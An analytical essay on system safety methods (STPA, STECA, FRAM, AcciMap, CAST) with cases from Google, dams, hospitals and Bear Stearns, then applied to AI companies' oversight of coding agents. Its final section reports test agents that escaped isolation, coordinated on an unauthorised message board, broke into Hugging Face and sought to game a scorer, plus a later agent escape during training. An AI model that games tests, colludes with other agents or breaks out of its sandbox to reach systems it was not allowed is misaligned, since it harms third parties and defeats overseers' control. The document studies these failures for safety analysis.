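Google has used STPA on its own software since at least 2021. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot study on service reliability in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. It quotes Google's 2021 report as saying that the analysis, if done at the outset, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

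Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google explain one outage in USENIX's *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024). SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping large online services running. Google gives some internal services a quota of computing resources, and a program called the rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its quota. The unsafe control action is to reduce a quota below what the service needs. Engineers had worked hard on the rightsizer's calculations but understood less about where its usage figures came from.

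In 2021 the rightsizer received a figure for a critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota to match. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could stop it, but it notified no one. The reduction then caused a significant outage. The rightsizer had processed the figure as its designers intended. Feedback was faulty in two places, between programs and between a program and the staff, and correcting either fault would probably have prevented the outage.

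Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that later analyses of some of Google's most complex systems took engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of scenarios in total, before any of them led to an outage. They do not say how many were serious. The claim about the four major incidents also depends on hindsight, because it is easier to find the cause of an outage that has already happened. The road-closure flaw is stronger evidence, since Klein found it before anyone had written the code. He and the developers found about three gaps in an hour and a half of analysis, in a design that everyone had been ready to approve.

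*STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes another analysis that took little work. It examined a programme that selected training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 hours of work in total. The slides describe the result as accurate but "not exhaustive".

These figures leave out the time people need to learn the method. Holthaus reports that only about half of those who registered for Google's first three-day workshop came. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not then try STPA on their own systems. Google has since been preparing short recorded lessons with homework, hoping that people will start an analysis before an expert joins them. The low effort per analysis may therefore depend on a few specialists who already know the method.

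### Objections and replies

An STPA can produce more items than anyone can act on. A system with 30 commands and 16 combinations for each has 480 combinations to consider, and each may contain several scenarios. The method does not rank them. Jeffrey Snover, who appears with Klein on Google's podcast, says engineers following the MIT approach are expected to solve every problem they find, which suits a nuclear plant but not commercial software. Klein says his team ranks scenarios by how many ways each can occur and, more importantly, by the cost of preventing it. He suggests it might be possible to remove 80 percent of the problems for 20 percent of the cost.

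That answer is practical for a map service but less convincing for a dam. The number of ways a scenario can occur depends partly on how finely the analysts divide it. A team that starts with the cheapest remedies may also leave the most dangerous problem until last.

Klein defends STPA's lack of probabilities by saying that accurate ones are very hard to get without many samples. This is a good point, since the model of accidental nuclear war included a probability based on no cases at all, and leaving such a number out is arguably more honest. But someone choosing between two safeguards still needs to know roughly how often each would help. For example, if the dam's owner can afford either a backup generator or faster forecasts, the choice depends on how often storms cut the power and how often the lake fills within six hours. Weather and power records could help estimate both, and the owner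 could then compare the two safeguards in the fault tree.

The dependence on the diagram is harder to answer. Suppose the duty manager's approval is an informal phone call that no written procedure mentions, and the analysts leave it out of the diagram. The response then appears to take four and a half hours instead of six and a half, with an hour and a half to spare. Choosing the level of detail is also difficult. Holthaus found that it was a major challenge to teach in a two-day workshop, even though the participants were drawing systems they knew.

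Supporters can reply that every method relies on some picture of the system, and that this one is small enough for people to check. Holthaus says a typical STPA diagram of a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, while a conventional data-flow diagram he calls relatively simple by the company's standards has 33. An operator who looks at the dam's control structure can see that the phone call is missing. This check works only if the analysts ask the operator and he is willing to tell them how the work is really done.

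A deeper disagreement is about how far safety should depend on people adapting to circumstances. *Safe by design?* (2020), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, contrasts Leveson with researchers in resilience engineering, who study how people keep complex systems working. Leveson thinks relying on such adaptation is dangerous, and that if a system needs it, the designers did not control the hazards properly. The resilience engineers think adaptation is unavoidable because complex systems are messy, and that it usually makes them safer.

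An operator who ignored the approval rule and started opening the gates at 3:00 would have them open by 4:30 and save the dam, though he might endanger people in the channel. An STPA team could write a rule for this, specifying when he may act alone and how he must first warn people downstream. But the team can write such rules only for situations it has foreseen, so the owner would still have to decide how much freedom to give the operator in unforeseen ones.

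## Applying system safety methods to companies that develop AI

A company that lets an AI agent write its software resembles the dam in that people and programs give the agent commands, rely on feedback about what it is doing, and can give a command too late. In a June 2026 workshop paper, Carlucci and colleagues examined such a company with three methods: STPA; STECA, a related method for checking a plan; and FRAM, which deals with everyday work.

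The company is fictional but based on public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on California and EU rules. It monitors its agents and reviews their code, and staff can report concerns. The aim was to find out what could still go wrong with these safeguards in place.

### Checking a plan for missing responsibilities

Fleming (2015), in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, designed Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) for systems that exist only as a "concept of operations", a general description of who will do what. *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) cites a 1984 estimate that 80 percent of safety decisions are made at this early stage. Engineers at this stage usually list hazards and rate each one. Fleming and Leveson show such a list for a planned US air traffic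 system, with causes such as "equipment failure" and "human error". They point out that all accidents come from hardware failures, software flaws or human error, so these entries are true but may not help the engineers much.

In STECA, the analyst turns the description into control loops. For each command in the plan, the analyst records who gives it, what it acts on and what feedback the controller receives. If the plan for a dam includes opening the gates before the lake reaches the crest, but not who gives the order, the analyst leaves that entry blank and reports the gap as a finding. The analyst also checks whether somebody is responsible for each safety constraint and whether controllers with related duties coordinate.

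AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from company safety frameworks, risk reports and the law. The resulting control structure has 21 rows, in which they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Companies describe their monitoring and code review in some detail, so most of the gaps there concern quantities, such as whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. The gaps in governance are more basic. Four actions have no named person or team to carry them out:

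| Action with no named executor | What the public sources do specify |
|---|---|
| Maintain the rules on which sensitive resources the model may access | The model's access can grow over time |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write quarterly summaries | California's SB 53 requires both |
| Pause or restrict a model, or switch to a weaker trusted one, if confidence in it falls | The company has some ability to do this |
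| Report safety incidents to the regulator | SB 53 sets a limit of 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |

The sources also name the mechanisms that control access, restrict the agent's commands, test changes to sensitive code and isolate the agent from other systems, but not who writes the rules that these mechanisms apply. Each exception to a rule may be sensible on its own. But code reviewers look at one change at a time, so it may be nobody's job to notice the combined effect of many exceptions.

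The study's most striking claim is that an executive can widen a model's deployment, by approving temporary internal use before a full audit, but no named person can narrow it. The study's own table weakens this claim, because it lists the same executive as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The study still identifies no one who can withdraw a model already in use when confidence in it falls. This gap is one of the four in the table above, so it should not count twice.

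Their table lists feedback as "absent" for both of the executive's decisions. This gap seems at least as serious as the previous one, although they do not draw attention to it. The executive presumably receives test results and advice, but the control structure does not show what information has to reach the executive before a model goes into use.

An empty cell also means something different here than it did for Fleming. An omission from the plan for an unbuilt system may well mean that nobody has decided, whereas a working company may only have left the answer unpublished. Carlucci and colleagues accept this and treat each gap as something companies should disclose or explain. Their case is strongest for the risk assessments and incident reports that California law requires, because outsiders need to know who is accountable for them.

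Combining several companies' documents adds further uncertainty because it can hide gaps. If one company names only who can pause a model and another names only who reports incidents, the composite company has both roles covered, although each real company lacks one. The paper also compares the plan's requirements with research, journalism and whistleblower accounts, and classifies each requirement as supported, contradicted or left open by that evidence. It does not report the totals, so readers cannot tell how often the evidence contradicted the plan.

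### When the order to stop comes too late

The most useful STPA result concerns an order to stop the agent. The oversight team gives the order, but only after the agent has produced something harmful. The authors trace this to four kinds of scenario:

- The team recognises the problem but has to follow a slow decision procedure.
- The alert waits in a queue or gets lost on the way.
- The alert arrives among so much routine data that nobody notices it in time.
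- Automated systems have already used the agent's output, so stopping the agent does not undo the harm.

At the dam, several individually acceptable delays added up to one that was too long, and the same can happen at a company that develops AI. In the reconstructed company, a person reviews a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends, and some tasks last for hours or a day. If the agent makes a harmful change one hour into an eight-hour task, and monitoring starts only when the task ends, a person sees the change seven and a half hours after it happened. Automatic filters can block some risky actions immediately, but only those they detect.

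The requirement has the same form as the one for the dam:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time in which the agent could do serious harm

To make oversight keep up with an AI agent, the company can speed up the oversight or slow down the agent. Carlucci and colleagues suggest limiting the agent's speed or holding back its output whenever the checks fall behind. This would reduce the speed that makes the agent worth using, so managers will be tempted to relax the limit.

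### Harm from ordinary variation

FRAM is better suited to harm that develops over months than to a loss that a late order causes in a single afternoon. Its inventor, the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, thinks that work goes well or badly for much the same reasons. Hollnagel (2018) explains in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* that instructions never cover every situation, so people adjust to the time, tools and information they have. These adjustments are approximate but nearly always good enough. Occasionally, several of them coincide and amplify each other, and the effect is out of proportion to any one adjustment. He calls this functional resonance, by analogy with the way small, repeated pushes can make a structure swing until it breaks.

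The analyst first lists the functions, or activities, that the work requires, such as "to review the code". Each function can have six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions that must hold before it starts, the resources it uses, whatever regulates it, and its time limits. Two functions are linked when the output of one serves as an input, a resource or some other aspect of the second. For example, monitoring produces a risk score, which helps to regulate code review. The analyst then considers how each output varies in practice, perhaps by arriving late or being vague, and what happens when several vary at once. Finally, the analyst recommends ways to monitor and manage the variation.

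Carlucci and colleagues used six functions. Four are the daily work of developing software with the agent, generating the code, adding it to the codebase and monitoring the agent. The other two provide the computing infrastructure and set the company's policies. The authors asked what would happen if several functions were at the poorer end of the acceptable range at the same time, and arrived at four patterns:

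- Safeguards weaken gradually and together.
- The company switches to a new model overnight, but the monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- The agent's code, tests and documentation accumulate until they become the standard that reviewers use to judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up confirming the explanation instead of judging the code independently. This can happen to careful reviewers too.

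The gradual weakening is especially worrying because it affects several safeguards at once. Staff grant more and more exceptions to permission rules. They remove alerts that have never caught anything. The review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, and all respond to the same pressures to work faster, reduce false alarms and trust an agent that has not caused trouble so far.

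Overall risk rises much more when all the safeguards weaken together than when only one does. Suppose a company has three independent safeguards, and each misses 10 percent of harmful changes. Together, they miss 1 harmful change in 1,000. If one safeguard starts to miss 30 percent, they miss 3 in 1,000. If all three do, they miss 27 in 1,000. A manager who checks each safeguard separately would find that it misses three times as many harmful changes as before, although the overall risk has increased 27 times. Even this calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and an AI that checks another AI's work may share its blind spots.

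Finding this pattern required a change to the study's own model. The model had treated the company's policies as fixed, which makes sense for a single coding task but not for a period of months. Hollnagel presents FRAM as a method with no built-in model of how a system works, but the analyst still decides what can vary. An analyst who had kept the policies fixed would have missed the drift.

### Prompts for each part of the control loop

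In an earlier paper, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Steve Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) also discuss gradual decline. Following Leveson, they argue that controls often deteriorate long before an accident, as people become complacent or their picture of the system goes out of date. They recommend regular audits and a review of every significant change. The two papers share an author, Sean Fillingham, so their agreement on gradual decline is not independent.

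The main contribution of Barrett and colleagues is a set of prompts for the last step of STPA, in which analysts look for the reasons behind unsafe commands. They take a simple control loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI, and ask how the properties of AI could undermine each part of it. This is a condensed version:

| Part of the loop | Relevant properties of AI | How people could lose control |
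|---|---|---|
| The controller's rules for acting | It works faster than people, and its owners come to depend on it | Staff react too slowly, or nobody is willing to shut down a system the business needs |
| The controller's process model | Its goals and abilities are hard to test and can change after an update | Staff think the AI is weaker, more capable or more obedient than it is |
| The controlled process | It can act independently and may have goals its designers did not intend | The AI carries out only some commands |
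| Sensors and actuators | Its reasoning is hard to inspect | Feedback is missing, late or false, or a correction takes effect too late |

The prompts are useful partly because they cover both an AI that resists its controllers and managers who will not switch off a profitable product. Researchers use "loss of control" for both, and an analyst who has only one in mind could easily overlook the other.

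The paper tests the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI to flag bomb threats in chat messages. In one scenario, staff decide to change what the AI looks for, but testing and approval delay the change while the suspects adopt new code words. In another, staff order the AI to flag a word so common that the alerts would overwhelm the people who read them. The AI ignores the order, and forcing it to comply makes a missed threat more likely. An analyst who assumed that obedience is always safe would probably miss this risk. The paper reports that the prompts were straightforward to apply, but its authors were testing their own work on a case they had made up. The paper does not compare the method with any others or claim that it is the best.

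The detailed analysis covers AI systems in operation, not their design or training. It excludes the managers and regulators above the controller, groups of interacting AI agents, systems that improve themselves, and people who deliberately undermine the controls. It also excludes cases in which an AI acts as the controller or assists a human one. It does not address how to give an AI safe goals or whether anyone should build a more capable one.

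Many of these exclusions apply to the company that Carlucci and colleagues describe. Five of its fifteen controllers are AI systems that monitor the agent, review its code or block its actions. An analyst at such a company could use the prompts for the people who supervise the agent directly, but would need different prompts for the AI systems between people and the agent.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work for AI far more capable than people. They point out that a chief executive already controls an organisation whose combined intelligence far exceeds his own. But they concede that AI may differ from people in its speed and in the scale on which it could deceive. If nobody could control such a system, they suggest, trying to model its controls might at least show the designers that they should not build it.

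### Work on paper and work in practice

Hollnagel distinguishes work as managers imagine it from work as people actually do it, and FRAM is mainly for studying the latter. *Aligning Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done Using FRAM on a Hospital Ward* (Tresfon, Brunsveld-Reinders and colleagues, 2022) used it to identify where daily practice differed from the written rules. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they had only the equivalent of the written rules, and they have not confirmed that any of their hazards or patterns occurs in practice. Their results show how safeguards could drift, but not whether or how far they have drifted at any company.

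STPA also works better when people who know the system take part. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of how to map the oversight of algorithms, notes that analysts typically consult designers, managers and operators, and proposes adding outsiders who represent the public interest. A few interviews at an AI company could probably establish who has the authority to pause a model, which is unclear from the public documents.

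FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is trying to do the job well, which would not be true of an agent that deliberately worked against the safeguards. None of the four patterns requires such an agent, so this limit does not undermine them, but a company that relied on FRAM alone would overlook one of the main concerns about advanced AI. The method also assumes that machines behave consistently. This assumption had to be set aside because an AI agent's output can vary as much as a person's, and much faster.

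They chose not to rank their findings because the frequencies and consequences needed for a ranking are not public. This leaves a company with about 50 gaps, 35 types of loss scenario and four FRAM patterns, but no guidance on where to start.

The authors used language models in all three analyses. For STPA, one model generated about 250 loss scenarios, and a separate instance grouped them into the 35 types. The authors checked the output but warn that using the models can skew which scenarios they considered, and they describe the results as candidates. A language model will probably list causes that people often write about and is less likely to include a local detail such as the duty manager's informal phone call at the dam.

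Software can catch some of the errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool that produces an STPA from a short description of a system, checks the structure of the analysis automatically and can have other models cross-check the content. These checks should help find missing entries and inconsistencies. But the user writes the description, and if it leaves out the phone call, the analysis will still lack it even if several models agree on the content.

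### Whether the findings needed these methods

Carlucci and colleagues argue, correctly, that all three methods produced findings that an analysis of the AI model alone would have missed. That is an easy standard to meet, because no test of a model can show who is allowed to pause it. A harder test would compare the methods with a careful person reading the same documents without them. They did not make that comparison, and such a reader could have found quite a lot. Any competent auditor would ask who can stop the agent and how soon they would know to do so. Slow approvals, ignored alerts and overworked reviewers are familiar problems in many organisations.

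The methods probably help most with finding omissions, which readers tend to notice less easily than mistakes on the page. STECA requires an entry for every controller and feedback channel, so a missing one is hard to overlook. For example, the company documents specify no feedback for the executive who approves deployment, which would be easy to miss in hundreds of pages but is obvious in the table. FRAM similarly showed that one set of policies shapes four different activities. The STPA results are less distinctive. Their general lesson about delay is important, but the model lacked the detail that made the dam calculation useful.

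The methods still required judgement. The researchers discarded two of their initial FRAM patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the company's safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. To their credit, they reported this, but they based the decisions on their knowledge of the subject, not on FRAM.

A company could test the methods with fairly little work. It could give the same internal documents to two teams, one using STECA and the other a short list of ordinary audit questions, and then ask staff which findings were correct and new to them. Testing for drift would take longer because it requires figures collected over months. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They propose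 that companies publish summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence, since some details could help an attacker. AI regulation does not generally require companies to disclose such figures.

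## Tracing an accident back to its organisational and structural causes

An accident investigator already knows which scenario happened. This makes the causes much easier to find than they are for an analyst working in advance, but it also makes it tempting to explain only that scenario and fix only what went wrong that day.

### From a timeline to causes

Suppose the fast-rising storm hits the hypothetical dam, the gates open half an hour too late, and the flood kills people in the city. Investigators usually begin with a timeline. Here it would start with the heavier rain at midnight, include the lake reaching the crest at 6:00, and end at 6:30, when the gates were open. Investigators have to choose where the timeline starts, and that choice excludes any earlier causes. A timeline of the Johnstown flood that started with the storm of 1889 would leave out the lowering of the dam's crest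 at least eight years before.

The next step is to ask why. In the "five whys" technique, the investigator asks why the event happened, then asks the same question about the answer, and repeats this about five times:

1. Why did water go over the dam? The gates were not open by 6:00.
2. Why not? The operator gave the order only at 5:00.
3. Why so late? The manager took two hours to approve it.
4. Why two hours? He was telephoning campsites to find out who was downstream.
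5. Why did he have to telephone? The dam has no cameras on the river channel.

The root cause, on this account, is the missing cameras. If cameras had cut the approval to half an hour, the gates would have been open at 5:00, early enough to stop the lake overtopping the dam. But the investigator could have answered the third question by saying that the forecast took three hours, which would have put the root cause in the forecast office. Both answers are true, but an investigator using this technique follows only one of them. Even with cameras, the delays would add up to five hours, so a storm that filled the lake in four and a half hours would overtop the dam again.

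Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, notes that many bodies still promote the technique in healthcare, including the World Health Organization and the English National Health Service, but finds that its popularity is not based on evidence that it works.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, developed a diagram called an AcciMap that keeps all the branches of causes leading to an accident. It arranges causes by level, with government at the top, followed by regulators and industry bodies, company management, technical managers, the people doing the work, and finally the equipment and its surroundings. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a cause can have several causes and effects of its own. In an AcciMap of the Taum Sauk collapse, the misplaced probes would be at the bottom, the superintendent's worries about lost output would be in the middle, and the income from a full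 reservoir would be higher up, with arrows to both the high water and the pressure on the superintendent. An empty level is also useful because it shows where to investigate next. If the investigator has nothing to write beside "regulators", the next step is to find out what the regulators knew.

### Where to stop

Five is an arbitrary number of questions, and an investigator can always ask another. The dam has no cameras because the owner would not pay for them, and the owner would not pay because electricity prices were low. Further questions could lead back to the history of the electricity market. Where to stop is the most important choice in the investigation because it determines who will have to change something. Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar kind of cause with a known cure. Operator error, with retraining as the cure, is a clear example.

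*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a real case from a large hospital, where a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. The investigators found that the surgeon had brought one lens into the operating room and an assistant had brought another, the wrong one, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a new protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, trained staff, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, another patient in the same hospital received the wrong lens, this time one the surgeon had chosen.

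The investigators had stopped at a procedure the hospital could rewrite. They could have asked why the two lenses were so easy to confuse, but the answer might have involved the manufacturer's packaging, which a hospital does not control. Peerally and colleagues describe how teams stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", one that leaves out anything the organisation considers beyond its remit or its means.

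An investigation can avoid going back too far by stopping where somebody could have decided differently, but that person may work for another organisation. A hospital can't redesign a lens box, for example, but it can still list the box as a cause and send the finding to the manufacturer and the regulator.

### The case against root cause analysis

Hospitals took root cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and much of the criticism of it comes from people who study hospitals. Peerally and colleagues first criticise the name, which suggests a single root cause. They think techniques such as timelines and the five whys add to this problem because they tend to produce a simple story rather than an account of interacting causes.

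Other problems relate more to who investigates. Airlines and nuclear plants use specialists, while hospitals typically use local staff, who have 45 days to investigate in the United States and 60 in the United Kingdom. Those staff know how the case ended, and hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. They also have to keep working with the people they investigate. They tend to propose weak remedies, such as reminders, and hospitals carry out only 45 to 70 percent of the proposed remedies, depending on the estimate.

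People may blame one person before the analysis has properly begun. *Root cause analysis gone wrong*, by Peerally and Dixon-Woods, discusses a case in which a hospital's patient safety officer tried to examine the system behind an error, but everyone involved had already decided that the anaesthesiologist was at fault. The hospital dismissed the anaesthesiologist, and the analysis led to no other change, so the next anaesthesiologist would have worked under the same conditions.

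Blame is sometimes appropriate. Peerally and colleagues point out that investigators in other industries do not aim to assign it, but courts and professional regulators still deal with recklessness and neglect. They want healthcare to separate investigation from discipline just as clearly. They also want hospitals to use methods such as FMEA before anyone is hurt. Their other proposals are to use professional investigators, involve patients and relatives, check whether remedies work, and analyse many incidents together. If ten hospitals each report one wrong lens, the packaging is much easier to identify as a cause. According to the patient-safety primer *Root Cause Analysis*, some people would rename the method "systems analysis". The new name might discourage the search for a single cause, but it would not give investigators more time or independence.

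These proposals are plausible, but Peerally and colleagues report no trials showing that they reduce accidents. The evidence against root cause analysis is also limited. One repeated lens error does not show how often such analyses fail, and a shortage of studies is a reason to doubt the method but does not prove that it is ineffective.

Investigators tend to find the kind of cause their accident model contains. An investigator who uses the domino model will probably find an operator who made a mistake, and one who uses the Swiss cheese model will probably find a missing safeguard. Safety researchers describe this as "what you look for is what you find". Professional training does not remove this tendency, because investigators may have learned their model there.

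### A bank failure as an engineering accident

Leveson's method for investigating accidents, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), applies the same ideas as STPA after an accident has happened. The investigator identifies the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it, draws the control structure as it was at the time, and works upwards through it. At each level, the investigator asks what people knew and believed, and why their decisions seemed reasonable to them. This is meant to limit both hindsight bias and blame. Analysts have also used CAST well outside engineering. For example, *Cyber Safety* (Van Eikema Hommes, Salim and colleagues, 2015) applies it to a cyberattack on the retailer TJX.

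Spencer (2012) used it in *Engineering Financial Safety*, a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, to analyse the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns during the financial crisis. On 13 March 2008 the bank told its main regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that it could not operate normally the next day. The bank's executives later compared the collapse to an act of God. Spencer, who had worked in finance as a technology consultant, chose the case partly because she objected to that excuse.

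CAST needs a process that somebody controls. Spencer used the bank's balance sheet, on which assets must equal liabilities plus equity (the owners' stake). She identified four hazards:

- The bank cannot pay its debts as they fall due.
- The bank owes more than it owns.
- The market cannot tell what a financial product is worth.
- The market cannot tell whether the bank is creditworthy.

The first two can occur separately. For example, a family may be unable to make this month's mortgage payment even though its house is worth far more than the loan.

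In Spencer's control structure, shareholders and an executive committee oversee the chief executive, who oversees the traders. The traders offer deals to lenders and other firms, and the balance sheet changes only when one of those firms accepts. The SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury oversee the bank and its markets, while credit rating agencies and the media tell the market how the bank is doing.

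Her main finding concerns the middle of this diagram, where the market both carried out the bank's commands, by lending and trading, and gave the bank information about its own condition. Once lenders and traders saw that the bank was in trouble, they were less willing to deal with it, just when it needed them most. The equivalent at the dam would be gate motors that fail to run when the gauge shows high water.

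The bank collapsed within days. On 3 March SEC inspectors found no significant problem with its reserves of cash and easily sold assets. On 10 March those reserves stood at $18 billion, and a rating agency downgraded 15 mortgage securities that the bank had issued. On 11 March Goldman Sachs declined to take over a $5 million position, a tiny amount for such firms. Goldman agreed on 12 March for a higher fee, but the media had already reported its refusal. The bank ran out of money on 13 March. Its executives had believed that lenders would always accept certain assets as security for loans, and had no plan for lenders refusing them.

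Spencer also used the diagram to explain the role of pay. Traders benefited directly from a profitable deal, but news of a loss reached them only after passing from the shareholders through the committee and the chief executive, if it reached them at all. Her recommendations include a single regulator for the whole financial sector, pay that reflects losses as well as gains, and a requirement that banks plan for losing any one source of funding.

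### How much CAST added

The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had already blamed risky mortgage assets, short-term borrowing, too much debt, weak management, pay that encouraged risk, and poor supervision by the SEC. Spencer acknowledges that her conclusions are not really new, but argues that they follow from a systematic method, while the commission told a story with villains and never explained how it had reached its conclusions.

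The comparison is fair about the mechanism. "It relied on short-term funding" describes a weakness, but the market's double role explains why that weakness brought the bank down within days. Her claim that CAST is objective is less convincing. She concluded that the lack of a single top regulator was a flaw partly because her diagram had no single top. Someone who thinks regulators should compete would have drawn the same diagram and seen no flaw. Her recommendations concern regulation because she chose to write about it. She also assumed that nobody committed fraud, so her analysis could not have found any. As an outsider, she had to treat the bank's managers and traders largely as one unit, and she says an analyst with inside knowledge would do better.

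### What a list of failed firms leaves out

A more familiar way to study the crisis is to list the firms that failed. The American Interest (2011) names eleven that went out of business, merged or needed massive government aid, including Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG. It also names four that survived, among them Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan Chase, and asks what they did differently.

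Anyone who starts from this list will probably look for causes inside each firm and miss the connections between firms. Goldman Sachs counts as a survivor, but Spencer notes that within about a year none of the five big Wall Street investment banks still existed in its old form. Goldman became a bank holding company, supervised by the Federal Reserve, in September 2008. Commercial banks had deposit insurance and could borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency, both of which make a run on a bank less likely. Investment banks lacked this protection, although they too depended on lenders who could withdraw their money overnight. On 11 March 2008 the Federal Reserve announced that it would start lending to investment banks at the end of the month, but Bear Stearns lasted only two more days.

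Heavy borrowing and mortgage securities were normal at all the big firms, so they can't explain why Bear Stearns fell first. An investigator would need to compare it with the survivors to answer that, and Spencer studied only one bank. The list can still help explain the whole crisis, which one bank's control structure can't do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The AI agents taking the test were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR,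 a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Hugging Face said that five datasets were the only customer content the intruders had reached, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

OpenAI's explanation changed over time. Its first statement, on 21 July, described a security incident during testing, with a review under the board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026). *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. One team found weak points in OpenAI's network while looking for a break-in, and another found a problem with the agents' training by examining their reasoning.

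OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, attributes the incident to a combination of causes. Training had reinforced cheating, so agents that could not solve a task looked for another way to pass. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The isolation had flaws that OpenAI did not know about. The company had also left out protections it uses for customers, such as automatic review of agents' actions. Its system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which it already used on many training runs, was not running on these tests.

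Staff had seen warnings as well. The technical report that OpenAI published on the same day gives the dates:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** an alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. They shut it down and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.
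- **11 to 13 July:** the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **19 and 20 July:** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network and connected it with the attack.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July what the message board meant. OpenAI concedes that it should have acted sooner on some early signals.

### Four explanations and their remedies

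METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many already had answers but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Hiding the solutions better would help if the agents were looking for solutions, but not much if they were trying to understand the scorer.

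Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that the scoring gave an agent the same failing mark whether it admitted failure or was caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which draws on an article in Fortune. An agent that could not solve its task therefore lost nothing by trying to cheat. The article also describes an industry in which safety checks compete with release deadlines.

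California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the attack on OpenAI's decisions as a company. He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, though no court has tested his claims. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because the company chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough oversight, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

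Arranged by level, as in an AcciMap, the explanations mostly fit together:

| Level | Proposed cause | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose | Court orders, penalties and compulsory independent investigations |
| Industry | Safety checks compete with release deadlines | Rules that bind all the competitors |
| Company leadership | The company tested dangerous models without enough oversight (alleged) | Conditions that a test must meet before it starts, and someone with the authority to refuse it |
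| Incident response | Staff saw warnings but did not stop the tests or make their meaning clear to leaders | Rules on whom to tell and who can stop a test |
| Test environment | The isolation had flaws, and the usual monitoring was missing | Stronger isolation and monitoring of every such test |
| Training and scoring | Cheating could pay, and admitting failure did not | Rewards for reporting an impossible task and stopping |

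OpenAI has announced remedies for the bottom three rows. It is building more isolated test environments, requires monitoring for its more capable models, and is training agents to stop safely when a task is impossible. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it is not. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

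The remedies also depend on each other. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. This is partly hindsight, since the company improved a monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened. More importantly, an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the test continued even after people investigated an alert.

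OpenAI has since introduced a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A later incident suggests that this may be hard in practice. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped during a training run, but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI had become faster at detecting such incidents but still took too long to decide and act.

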